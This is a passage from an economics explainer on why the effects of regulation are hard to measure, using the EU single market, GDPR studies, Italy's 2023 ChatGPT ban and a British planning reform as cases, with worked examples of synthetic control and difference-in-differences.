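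National totals alone would not be enough to determine a law's economic effect, even after it took effect. Suppose a rule on AI reduced annual US productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points, half the size of the revision that BLS made in March 2026. After a decade, the economy would be about 1% smaller, a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But nobody could distinguish that loss in the national figures from a routine correction to the count of hours worked.

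## The European single market, a predicted gain measured afterwards

Economists have spent more than thirty years trying to find the effect of the European single market in national economic totals. In 1985 the European Commission proposed about 300 measures to remove the remaining barriers between member states' markets, such as border checks and conflicting product rules. Governments agreed to complete the programme by January 1993. In 1988 a Commission project under Paolo Cecchini projected that it would raise GDP by 4.3% to 6.4%. None of the AI claims has a comparable record, in which officials published a number for a specific programme, governments carried out most of it, and many researchers then checked the result.

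### How the Cecchini report reached its range

The economists behind the report added up four stages, as Peck (1989) explained in *Industrial Organization and the Gains from Europe 1992*.

| Stage | Gain (% of GDP) | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Border costs | 0.2–0.3 | Less paperwork and waiting at frontiers |
| Other barriers to production | 2.0–2.4 | Compatible product rules and open public procurement |
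| Scale | 2.0–2.1 | Fewer, larger plants with lower costs |
| Competition | 1.6 | Firms that lose a protected home market cut waste |

The stages add up to 5.8–6.4%. A second method estimated the effects of scale and competition together at 2.1%, for a total of 4.3–4.8%. The published range of 4.3–6.4% runs from the low end of the second estimate to the high end of the first.

Procurement was one of the larger items, at 18 billion ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro). Consultants compared the prices that governments paid for goods such as telephone equipment and trains, then estimated the savings from buying from the cheapest supplier in the Community. About 40% of the gain depended on suppliers merging or closing. The gain also depended on governments no longer favouring domestic firms. Governments had formally committed to this since about 1970, yet only 2% of public contracts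 went to firms from other member states.

The figures for scale and competition have less evidence behind them. Economists simulated ten industries and calculated the indirect gains in each as a multiple of the direct savings. The multiple was zero for farming, one for textiles and six for motor vehicles. They then extended these multiples to the rest of the economy and assumed that the five countries without enough data would gain as much as the other seven.

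Peck used the car industry to show how much the estimated gains depended on the simulations' assumptions. The model gave a gain of 12 billion ECU if carmakers competed by choosing how much to produce and buyers had no loyalty to national brands. If firms could still charge their home customers more, the gain was 1.3 billion. If firms competed on price, it was about 0.9 billion under either assumption about buyers. A separate study of the car industry found savings of 2.6 billion. The Commission's economists used the 12 billion figure, and Peck concluded that the analysis "does not pass a sensitivity test".

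His own guess was a gain of about 2%. He reasoned that removing industrial tariffs in 1968 had produced a gain of about 1%, and he doubled that because the new programme was more comprehensive. He more or less admitted that this was no better grounded than the figure he was criticising. The economist Richard Baldwin thought the report's estimate was too low. In 1989 he projected about 13%, and up to 33% in one scenario, because he included the extra investment and innovation that higher productivity would encourage. Cecchini's team had judged those effects too hard to measure. Projections made before the programme took full effect therefore ranged from 2% to 33%.

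### Later estimates from models and history

The first official assessment, the European Commission's *The Impact and Effectiveness of the Single Market* (1996), estimated that the programme had raised income in 1994 by 1.1% to 1.5% and created 300,000 to 900,000 jobs. Much of the legislation had come into force only in 1994 or 1995, so a small effect was to be expected. The report also warned that the effect was hard to isolate, since the same decade had brought German reunification, new member states, bigger regional subsidies and the spread of information technology.

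A decade later, Commission economists Ilzkovitz, Dierx and colleagues (2007) made a new estimate in *Steps towards a deeper economic integration*, putting the gain at 2.2% of GDP in 2006. Drawing on earlier studies, they assumed that the programme had cut firms' mark-ups (the margin of price over cost) by 0.9 percentage points and raised multifactor productivity by 0.5%, then used a model of the economy to calculate the effect on GDP. The method resembles the Common Sense Institute's use of a 1% cost increase in Colorado, except that these inputs came from research on the policy itself. The 2.2% also includes gains from opening electricity and telecommunications to competition and from the EU's 2004 enlargement, so the original programme's share is smaller.

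Boltho and Eichengreen (2008), in *The Economic Impact of European Integration*, used history instead. According to *The benefits of Brentry*, a press article, they considered what would have happened at critical moments if integration had not moved forward, then made a rough judgement of its overall effect. They suspected the effect was small, so they chose assumptions that would exaggerate it wherever they could, but still concluded that European incomes would be only about 5% lower without the EU. That estimate covers everything the EU has done, including the euro, so their figure for the single market alone would presumably be lower.

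The Commission's more recent figure is much higher. *Quantifying the Economic Effects of the Single Market in a Structural Macromodel* (in 't Veld, 2019) estimates what Europe would lose without the single market by putting trade barriers back into a model. With average tariffs of 3.5% on goods and regulatory barriers equivalent to a 10.3% tariff, GDP in the model fell by 6.6%. The loss was 8.7% if manufacturers facing less competition also raised their mark-ups.

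Two of his choices make the programme look more valuable. He used estimates of regulatory barriers between the EU and the United States, assuming that barriers between France and Germany would be similar. He also counted the return of tariffs, although the original members had already abolished tariffs on each other's industrial goods in 1968, before the programme of the 1980s. A trade model by Thierry Mayer and colleagues, which 't Veld cites for comparison, shows how much this matters. It gives a loss of 5.5% if Europe went back to world trade rules, but 4.4% if it kept an ordinary free trade agreement. The 4.4% is closer to the question that Cecchini's team asked.

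### How synthetic control builds a comparison country

All these economists had to imagine a Europe without the programme, whereas a researcher using synthetic control builds one from countries that did not take part. The researcher chooses a "donor pool" of such countries and a list of characteristics that help predict income, such as investment and education. A computer then finds the weighted mix of donors that most closely matches the participating country before the policy began. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 100%.

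Campos, Coricelli and Moretti (2019), in *Institutional integration and economic growth in Europe*, used this method to estimate the effect of joining the EU. Their synthetic Spain is 37% Brazil, 36% New Zealand and 27% Canada, and these weights stay fixed after Spain joins. If income per head in a later year were $10,000 in Brazil, $20,000 in New Zealand and $30,000 in Canada, synthetic Spain's would be $19,000. If the real Spain's were $21,000 that year, the researchers would attribute the gap of about 11% to membership.

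The gap includes the effects of everything that affected only Spain or only its donors after the chosen date. A close match over many earlier years makes it more likely that the two would have continued on the same path, but does not guarantee it.

Campos and colleagues estimated that, without membership, the average new member's income per head would have been about a tenth lower over its first decade. Greece was the exception, with income about 17% lower than its synthetic twin's. They repeated the calculation with a thousand randomly chosen donor pools for each country, and the results broadly held up.

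The only synthetic control estimate of the single market as a whole is higher still. Lehtimäki and Sondermann (2020), in *Baldwin vs. Cecchini revisited*, combined the founding members into one unit and matched it, using data from 1964 to 1992, to a synthetic Europe made up of 47% United States, 37% Israel, 15% Japan and 1% Australia. By 2008 the real Europe's income per head was about 22% higher than the synthetic one's. The gap fell to 15% without Israel in the donor pool and to 12% without the United States, so they reported a range of 12–22%.

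### Placebo tests and their limits

A gap is convincing only if it is unusually large. To check this, researchers run a placebo test in which they pretend each donor country adopted the policy and build a synthetic version of that country from the others. If countries outside the single market show similar gaps, the original gap could easily be chance.

Lehtimäki and Sondermann ran the test on ten countries. Argentina and Chile had larger gaps than Europe, but their synthetic versions had matched them poorly even before 1993. The standard remedy is to divide the mismatch after 1993 by the mismatch before it. Europe's ratio was higher than that of any of the ten countries. If the single market had no effect and Europe and the ten countries were all equally likely to rank first, Europe would have a one in eleven chance of doing so, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

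Researchers can also move the assumed start date. Lehtimäki and Sondermann tried each year from 1987 to 1992 and got similar results. But governments had already agreed the programme by then, and companies may have been preparing for it. A stricter test would be to use a date well before the programme, such as 1978, and check that no gap opened up.

There are other reasons to doubt the top of their range. Japan's slump in the 1990s followed a collapse in its property and share prices and had nothing to do with Europe. If the slump left Japanese incomes 20% lower than they would have been, it would account for about 3 points of the gap. Ilzkovitz and colleagues also reported that EU income per head had grown more slowly than America's over the previous ten years. If Europe had merely kept pace with the United States from 1993 to 2008, Israel and Japan would have had to fall about a third behind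 Europe to produce a gap of 22%. A shortfall that large is hard to believe, although the two studies cover different years and may measure income differently.

Synthetic control fails when a change reaches every country at once. Suppose a new technology raises income by 5% in Spain, Brazil, New Zealand and Canada. Income in both the real and the synthetic Spain rises by 5%, so the gap between them does not include the gain. The method therefore cannot measure the total gain from AI, which companies in most countries can buy, but it could in principle measure the effect of a rule that only one country adopts. If a worldwide shock hurts some countries more than others, researchers may also mistake the uneven damage for an effect of the policy. For this reason Campos and colleagues stopped their analysis in 2008, before most of the damage from the financial crisis.

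### Several policies in one gap

Synthetic control also cannot divide a gap among policies that arrive together. For Ireland, Lehtimäki and Sondermann found a gap of 81%. They doubted that trade and competition could explain so much, and pointed to multinational companies that moved production there for its low taxes and light regulation. Spain's 35% gap includes the effects of domestic reforms and EU subsidies. Germany's 14% gap probably understates the single market's effect, because an earlier synthetic control study found that reunification had left West German incomes about 8% lower by 2003.

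The estimate for EU membership has the same problem because it does not separate the benefits of trade, investment and migration, according to the Dutch study *Trade benefits of the EU and the Internal Market* by CPB.

Much of the difference among the estimates comes from what each one counts as the policy.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission (1996) | 1994 with and without the programme | 1.1–1.5% |
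| Ilzkovitz and colleagues | 2006 with and without the programme, energy and telecoms reform, and enlargement | 2.2% |
| Boltho and Eichengreen | Europe with and without the EU | About 5% |
| in 't Veld | The single market and a return to world trade rules | 8.7% |
| Campos and colleagues | New members and their synthetic twins, over ten years | About 10% |
| Lehtimäki and Sondermann | Founding members and a synthetic Europe | 12–22% |

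### Was the Cecchini report right?

The best defence of the Cecchini report is that its projection depended on every member state removing every barrier, which never happened. In 1997, nearly 30% of the directives were still missing from at least one member state's national law, and most service industries were still hard to enter from abroad. Ilzkovitz and colleagues thought that removing most of the remaining barriers could double their estimated gain of 2.2%, which would just reach the bottom of Cecchini's range. Cecchini's report also left out any lasting effect on innovation.

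But ministers wanted to know what the programme would achieve, and a projection is a poor guide if the condition it depends on is unlikely to be met. Governments' record on procurement already gave reason to doubt that it would be. The study also used the most favourable simulation for cars and did not count the cost of closing factories, although 207 of the Community's 739 footwear firms disappeared in its model.

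Later reviewers have more often found the gain disappointing than doubted that it existed. Mariniello, Sapir and Terzi (2015), in *The Long Road towards the European Single Market*, and Micossi (2016), in *Thirty Years of the Single European Market*, concluded that the benefits had fallen short of expectations. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, reviewed existing studies and found a significant positive effect on GDP.

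The report seems to have been right about the direction of the effect but probably too optimistic about its size, perhaps by a factor of two. The estimates closest to the original programme are 2.2%, from Ilzkovitz and colleagues, and 4.4%, from Mayer's comparison with a free trade agreement. If the synthetic control results are right, however, the report was far too cautious. Later estimates range from about 1% to 22%, so at least one of them would support almost any projection made in 1988.

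### One directive among 300

Economists can sometimes separate the effects of overlapping policies. *Complex Europe*, by Heiland, Felbermayr and Groeschl, uses a trade model to estimate the individual effects of the single market, the customs union, the euro and the Schengen area of passport-free travel. This is possible because countries belong to different combinations of these arrangements. Norway, for example, is in the single market but outside the customs union.

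The single market's directives offer much less variation, since every member had to adopt all of them. Dividing the total gain by 300 would not show what each measure contributed, because the measures depend on one another. A rule that lets a French manufacturer sell the same boiler in Germany is worth less if its lorries still queue at the border. As with the two invented policies, repealing either that rule or the measure that ended the queues could lose the gain from having both.

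The total is also too uncertain to show the effect of a single directive. Ilzkovitz and colleagues cited a projection that the Services Directive, a law meant to open service industries to foreign firms, would add 0.5% to 1% to GDP. The range that Lehtimäki and Sondermann reported for the whole programme is 10 percentage points wide, at least ten times that projected gain.

Researchers have a better chance of isolating a rule's effect if they look at outcomes closer to the rule. In its 1996 review, the Commission reported that differences in consumer prices between member states had narrowed between 1985 and 1993, as the standard measure of dispersion fell from 22.5% to 19.6%. For energy, where national markets were still closed, dispersion rose from 21.1% to 31.7%. Delays in national legislation can help too, because when one country applies a directive two years before another, researchers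 can compare the two in the meantime. Such evidence could help a researcher estimate what a directive did to prices or trade in its own industry. Turning that estimate into a share of GDP would still require a model like in 't Veld's, with assumptions about how the rest of the economy responds.

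## What researchers could measure about the GDPR and Italy's ChatGPT ban

The EU introduced the single market through about 300 measures over many years, but its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply across the EU on one day, 25 May 2018. Researchers could track outcomes the rule was likely to affect directly, such as investment in start-ups and the amount of data companies store. They have studied its economic effects more than those of any other digital law. People estimating the cost of AI laws draw on this work, as the Common Sense Institute did for Colorado.

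The GDPR gives people in the EU the right to see, correct and delete the data that organisations hold about them. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and must keep it secure. Regulators can fine them up to 4% of their worldwide annual revenue.

### Difference-in-differences in four numbers

Most of the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar unaffected group. The invented figures below show how many start-up deals investors make each month.

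| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| United States | 100 | 110 | +10 |

Europe went from 100 deals to 90, but that drop may understate the law's effect, because the American market grew by 10 deals over the same period. Assuming Europe would have grown as much without the law, it would have had 110 deals. The estimated effect is therefore a loss of 20 deals, or 18% of 110.

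The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends before the policy. As with synthetic control, a close match supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) estimates the GDPR's effect on trackers, software that records what visitors do on a website. Before the GDPR, publishers subject to it used an average of 7.3 more trackers than the comparison group. Afterwards, they used 3.4 more, averaging 22.8 trackers each. They would have averaged 26.7 if the gap had stayed at 7.3, so the estimated effect is a reduction of about 15%.

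### What breaks the comparison

In the review *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, Johnson (2022) explains that it is unusually hard to find a group the GDPR did not affect. The law reached all EU countries at once, so any other shock that hit Europe after May 2018 could look like its effect. The law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and some multinationals applied their new privacy practices worldwide.

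The GDPR can change the comparison group used to measure its effect. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that sites aimed at audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR does not bind, also cut their links to technology suppliers. A study that treated those sites as unaffected would underestimate the law's effect.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compares EU and non-EU visitors to the same 1,104 websites, which removes the effect of changes in a site's general popularity. But the researchers warn that their estimate for one well-publicised fine may also reflect other developments across the EU.

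It is also unclear when the GDPR began to affect companies, because the EU passed it in April 2016, two years before it applied, and some companies prepared early. In surveys, most companies said they were still not compliant at the deadline. The studies measure the law's effect as companies followed it and regulators enforced it, often loosely in the first years.

### Venture capital

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared technology start-ups in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018, using 21,726 deals from Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding. Investment in the two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR applied. Afterward, EU start-ups made 17.6% fewer deals a week than the American trend implied, and raised 39.6% less per deal.

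The study had only about four months of data after the deadline, and the size of the effect depended on the method. The estimated fall in deals was 9% with a different statistical model and 23% when the economists left out May 2018. The Colorado forecast used the study's main results.

The think tank ITIF reported a larger drop, of more than 50% since the GDPR, in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018). ITIF appears to have combined the two results, since 17.6% fewer deals, each 39.6% smaller, would raise about half as much money. But when Jia and colleagues estimated the total amount raised directly, one version of their calculation gave a fall of 26.5%. Both figures are relative to American start-ups, so neither shows how much European investment fell from its earlier level.

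Using data from 2014 to 2019, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, estimated a larger fall in the number of deals, with 26.1% fewer a month than expected from the comparison with the United States. The result was similar when they compared against start-ups in other countries, including Canada, Israel and India. The fall was largest in the first six months, and some of it lasted into 2019.

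In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimated that deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but that estimate was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals that Europeans led, which offset part of the decline.

A revised version under the same title, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), accounts better for Europe-wide shocks. It adds a third comparison, between industries that rely heavily on data and those that do not. A recession in Europe would tend to hurt both, so most of its effect would drop out. The economists found a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds that had American investors and no EU investors. This is more convincing evidence that the GDPR changed investment, but it covers only one type of deal and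 does not show how much total investment fell.

### The disputed third of Google's apps

The most dramatic finding about the GDPR rests on weaker evidence. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps.

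They compared the store before and after the law, with no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated apps at the time because they did not meet technical requirements it had announced in December 2017. The number of apps started to fall in spring 2018, more than a month before the GDPR applied, with a drop of about 117,000 in a single day.

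Apps in Apple's store also had to follow the GDPR, so they are not an unaffected comparison group. The store lost about 8% of its apps in the period before the law and 10% in the quarters after it. If the GDPR alone had driven out a third of the apps in Google's store, Apple's should have lost many more than it did.

Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and judged that they came too early or too late to explain the drop. The Oxford researchers argue that Janßen and colleagues missed Google's clean-up of old apps. This reply is persuasive about the apps that disappeared, though Apple had fewer neglected apps to lose because it charged developers a yearly fee and had always removed old apps. It is less persuasive about the fall in new apps, which a purge of old ones cannot directly explain. Google's stricter reviews might account for some of that fall, but nobody can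 say how much without the company's removal records. The Oxford researchers accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable.

### Effects that faded

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that provide websites with advertising, video and visitor statistics. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, appearing as a user in France. One week after the GDPR began to apply, the sites used 15% fewer vendors. They tended to keep the big ones, especially Google and Facebook, so market concentration, the degree to which a few companies dominate, rose by 17%.

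By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels overall, except in advertising, where vendor use was still about 6% lower and concentration 6% higher. One likely reason for the return is weak enforcement, as regulators repeatedly criticised the industry but issued no fines there until the end of 2020.

The return to earlier levels does not prove that the effect had ended. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so without the GDPR they might have used more by the end of 2018 than at the start. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group for estimating that growth, so they put more weight on the first week's result. For the same reason, it would be wrong to treat either the 15% or the later zero as the law's lasting effect.

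Company profits followed a similar pattern. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) studied 276,638 patent-holding companies outside the EU, comparing those in industries that sell more to EU consumers with those in industries that sell less. Among technology companies, the more exposed ones had 2.1% lower profits after the GDPR, while their sales did not change. The effect tapered off after a year, which suggests much of the cost was a one-off adjustment. Frey and Presidente do not necessarily regard the link as causal, since exposure to EU consumers could be correlated with other things that affect profits.

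An earlier version of their work, which they described in VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, covered companies in 61 countries and estimated a much larger effect. Tech Monitor reported its estimate that the average affected company lost 8.1% of its profits and 2.2% of its sales. The two versions cover different groups of companies, so the fall from 8.1% to 2.1% is not simply a correction. Someone citing the GDPR as a guide to AI rules could still pick whichever figure suits their argument.

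Research described in Johnson's review covered nearly 267,000 EU and US companies and found that the GDPR had no significant effect on profit margins overall, though margins fell by 1.9% in data-intensive industries. Other researchers found no apparent effect on the amount of content websites provide or on physical connections between internet networks.

### From stored data to production costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring an economy-wide cost. It uses data on about 37,000 companies that rented storage and computing from a large cloud provider. The economists compared companies that used data centres only in Europe with companies in the same industry that used them only in the United States and had similar usage before the GDPR. Two years after the GDPR applied,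 the companies using European data centres stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than expected from the comparison.

These effects were still large after two years, unlike the effect on the number of website vendors. The economists got similar results when they excluded companies that used several cloud providers, so switching to competitors is unlikely to explain the effects.

Researchers used a model of how companies combine data with computing to convert lower data use into a cost. The model treats the GDPR as an extra charge on data. An average charge of 22.4% would explain why European companies' data use fell by more than their computing use. The charge was larger for small companies, at 29% for the smallest fifth and 14% for the largest.

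The effect on total costs is much smaller because data storage accounts for 23% of what companies spend on data and computing, and that spending is itself a small part of their costs.

| | Software | Other services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Data and computing as a share of total costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
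| Rise in total production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Annual cost (€ billion) | 4.0 | 12.5 | 1.6 |

For software, 5.3% of 11.8% is about 0.6%. The economists multiplied each industry's percentage by its contribution to euro-area GDP in 2018 and got a total of €18.1 billion a year, about 0.17% of the three industries' output. Even software's 0.6% is below the 1% that the Common Sense Institute assumed for hospitals and estate agents under Colorado's narrower law.

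The €18.1 billion covers only costs that rise with the amount of data a company uses. It leaves out multinational companies' responses, any loss of innovation, and fixed costs such as appointing a data protection officer. Applying the percentages to companies' total costs would give a larger sum, because those costs include goods and services bought from others, which an industry's GDP does not count. Only the falls in storage and computing come directly from the difference-in-differences comparison. The rest of the calculation relies on the model and on surveys of companies' spending on information technology.

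The benefits are just as hard to measure. Johnson's review cites a survey of Polish university students whose answers implied that four of the GDPR's data rights were worth €6.50 per person per month. If all 340 million people in the euro area valued them that much, the total would be about €27 billion a year, more than the €18.1 billion in costs. Students' answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what everyone would pay, so the comparison shows only that the benefits could be as large as these costs.

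### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. The ban was easier for researchers to study than the GDPR because companies could not prepare for it and people in neighbouring countries still had access to ChatGPT.

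*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used hourly records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare users in Italy with users in other European countries. Before the ban, both groups released software at similar rates through the day. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian output fell by about half, then recovered. Activities that ChatGPT doesn't help with, such as adding a member to a project, hardly changed, which is evidence that the ban caused the fall.

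Italians soon got around the block by using a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, or the Tor network, which hides a user's location. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. The quick recovery therefore does not show that programmers could do without AI.

Two later studies disagree about how ChatGPT access affected novice programmers. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up with more users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more during the ban, while experienced ones produced less on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared weekly activity in Italy with activity in France and Portugal before the ban, during it, and after OpenAI restored access. It estimated that access raised productivity by about 6%, with novices benefiting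 most. Both studies examined the same ban and the same website, so their results for novices probably differ because they measured output differently and compared Italy with different countries.

Because of the workarounds, these estimates also measure the effect of the official block, not of losing access to AI. If half of Italian users had kept their access, for example, a 6% average effect would imply a 12% effect on the other half. A similar ban would probably hurt programmers more today, because AI tools are much more capable than they were in 2023.

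### Nine per cent of what?

The estimated effect on share prices was much larger. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies with greater exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. A version dated three days later added that smaller companies suffered more. The paper also drew on similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova.

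A month without ChatGPT cannot plausibly have reduced a company's value by 9%. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by less than 0.6%. Investors may have feared a long ban or further restrictions on AI in Italy. Other news may also have affected the exposed companies more than the rest. The 9% therefore measures investors' expectations in one month, not lost output.

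The result is also a gap between two groups of companies, so it would be 9 points whether exposed shares fell by 9% and the others stayed level, or exposed shares stayed level and the others rose by 9%. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), a press release from Bertomeu's university, nevertheless presented the result as harm to businesses and the economy.

The same team later found a more direct effect in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues). Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. News about a company would reach both groups, so it is less likely to explain the difference. But nobody has worked out what the missing forecasts were worth to the economy.

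### Why the local effects do not add up to a national one

The main difficulty is that a law can move deals between the regions being compared. Suppose investors moved the 10 extra American deals in the invented table from Europe because of the law. Europe would then have lost 10 deals, and the two regions together would have lost none. Difference-in-differences would still give an effect of −20, because it counts the move twice, once as Europe's loss and once as growth that Europe missed.

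Jia, Jin and Wagman gave this warning about their own first estimate. The error for Europe alone may be modest. Annual venture investment is about 0.7% of GDP in the United States and 0.2% in the EU, which makes the American market nearly four times as large, so deals that moved there would raise the American total by a smaller percentage than they lowered Europe's. If every lost European deal had moved to America, the true European fall would be about 22% instead of the estimated 26%, but the combined loss to the two economies could be close to zero.

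The opposite error occurs when a law affects both groups, because any effect that is the same in both cancels out, as with synthetic control. If the GDPR also discouraged investment in American start-ups that serve Europeans, the American figure would fall too, and the comparison would miss that part of the loss. If Italy's ban made French companies more cautious about ChatGPT, the cost in France would lower the estimate for Italy.

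Jia and colleagues also estimated job losses. They put the loss of investment in EU start-ups up to three years old at roughly $3.7 billion a year, then divided this by the money such companies raise per employee per year, which could be anywhere from $123,000 to $1.02 million. This gave 3,604 to 29,819 lost jobs. Even the top figure is about 0.01% of EU employment, and the calculation does not account for people finding work elsewhere.

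### From a fall in deals to a change in GDP

Estimating the effect on GDP takes more steps. Venture investment of 0.2% of GDP is about €32 billion a year in an economy of €16 trillion, roughly the size of the EU in 2018 with Britain included. If the number of deals fell by 26.1% and their average size did not change, start-ups would raise about €8 billion less each year, or 0.05% of GDP.

That €8 billion is a fall in funding, not in output. Buying shares in a start-up does not raise GDP until the start-up spends the money on producing something. The main loss would come later, from products that nobody developed. To estimate that loss, an economist has to decide how long the fall in funding lasts, how much of the money other investors or lenders replace, and how much each euro would have added to annual output.

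The table applies three sets of invented answers to the same 26.1% fall, with GDP held at €16 trillion.

| Duration of the fall | Lost funding that others replace | Output per year from each €1 invested | Loss in annual GDP after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Half | €0.20 | 0.01% (€1.7 billion) |
| 10 years | Half | €0.20 | 0.05% (€8 billion) |
| 10 years | None | €0.50 | 0.26% (€42 billion) |

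In the first row, start-ups miss out on about €17 billion over two years, others replace half of it, and the remaining €8 billion, roughly, would have produced €1.7 billion a year. The third row gives a loss 25 times as large from the same measured fall in deals. The data from 2014 to 2019 are not enough to determine even the first column, because they end about a year and a half after the GDPR began to apply.

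## A British planning reform scored by the official forecaster

Researchers measured how far start-up deals fell after the GDPR, but had no agreed way to turn that fall into a change in GDP. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) faced a similar problem in March 2025, when it estimated how much a change to England's planning rules would add to the economy. The OBR is an independent fiscal institution, a public body that forecasts or checks a government's finances without taking instructions from ministers, similar to the Congressional Budget Office in the United States. The British government uses the OBR's forecasts to set its budgets.

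The OBR scored the reform in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), meaning it included the estimated effect in its official forecast. It expected the reform to raise GDP by 0.2% by 2029–30 and, if the reform stays in force, by 0.4% by 2034–35. The government called this the biggest boost to growth the OBR had ever forecast from a "zero-cost policy", according to the BBC's *Housebuilding plans forecast to boost economy by £6.8bn*.

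Zero cost here means no direct cost to the Treasury. The estimate leaves out the loss of open countryside because GDP does not measure it. The estimate also helped ministers, because the reform accounted for most of a £3.5 billion rise in expected tax receipts in 2029–30. The government expected to meet its main budget target that year with only £9.9 billion to spare.

### From a rule change to 170,000 homes

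In December 2024 the government revised the National Planning Policy Framework, which guides English councils' decisions on building. The revision raised housing targets and required some councils to release parts of the green belt, the protected land around cities. It also strengthened a presumption in favour of development, under which a council may have to release more land unless the harm would significantly outweigh the benefits. Outside estimates suggest up to 15% of the green belt could become available.

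The OBR judged that builders would use this land to add 170,000 homes over five years, raising the total from about 1.1 million to 1.3 million. The estimate depends on how councils and builders respond. A shortage of construction workers or local opposition could make it too high, and cheaper factory-built housing could make it too low. The forecasters therefore also modelled about 100,000 fewer homes and 100,000 more, which gave GDP gains of 0.1% and 0.3%.

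The forecaster had firmer evidence on prices. It projected that the extra homes would increase the housing stock by 0.5% and reduce the average house price by about 0.9%, in line with published studies of how prices respond to supply.

### From homes to GDP

The reform would lead to 67,000 extra homes in 2029–30 alone, at about £240,000 each, or £16 billion of construction. The OBR counted only £6 billion of this as a gain because it expected the economy to have little spare capacity by then, so most of the extra building would displace other spending through higher interest rates and prices.

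About £2 billion of the £6 billion is housing services, the value of having somewhere to live. GDP includes both the rent that tenants pay and "imputed rent", an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Spread over 170,000 homes, £2 billion is about £12,000 per home per year, a plausible rent.

The OBR's *The supply-side impact of planning reforms* explains the other £4 billion as higher productivity in construction. A hectare of London housing land is worth about £22 million, compared with £25,000 for a hectare of farmland. When a council lets a builder put homes on a field, the same workers and materials produce something more valuable than they would have elsewhere.

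Forecasters assumed that land makes up half the value of the new homes, and that half of the rise in land value counts as construction output, with the rest going to landowners. Half of £240,000 is £120,000, and half of that is £60,000 per home, which comes to about £4 billion across 67,000 homes.

The evidence for both judgements covers a wide range. Large housebuilders report that land costs them 15–20% of a home's sale price, though this leaves out some of the increase in value that planning permission brings. In national wealth data, land makes up over 70% of the value of all housing. Outside estimates of the landowners' share of the uplift from planning permission range from half to more than three-quarters, and the OBR chose the low end, which is the most favourable to builders. The table shows how much the gain changes with other choices from the evidence.

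| Land's share of a home's value | Builders' share of the uplift | Gain per home | Total gain in 2029–30, including housing services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (as the OBR assumed) | £60,000 | £6.0 billion |
| 50% | 25% | £30,000 | £4.0 billion |
| 20% | 25% | £12,000 | £2.8 billion |
| 70% | 50% | £84,000 | £7.6 billion |

The gain therefore runs from about 0.1% to 0.25% of GDP even if the OBR's forecast of the number of homes is right. Its low and high scenarios vary only the number of homes, so they understate the uncertainty. The £4 billion also depends on how many homes builders complete each year. If construction returned to its old rate, that part of the gain would disappear, leaving only the gain from housing services.

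### The homes that have not appeared

In October 2026 the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) cut the forecast for new housing by 190,000 homes over five years. The cut is larger than the 170,000 homes credited to the reform, though it covers a slightly later period. The OBR had expected annual additions to the housing stock to reach 305,000 in 2029–30 and now expects 260,000 in 2030–31.

The forecasters still kept their planning estimate, and attributed the cut to weak demand, higher interest rates, rising building costs, and taxes and rules outside the planning system, such as those on building safety. Keeping the estimate was consistent with the cut because the 170,000 was the difference between two projections, and a weak housing market lowers both.

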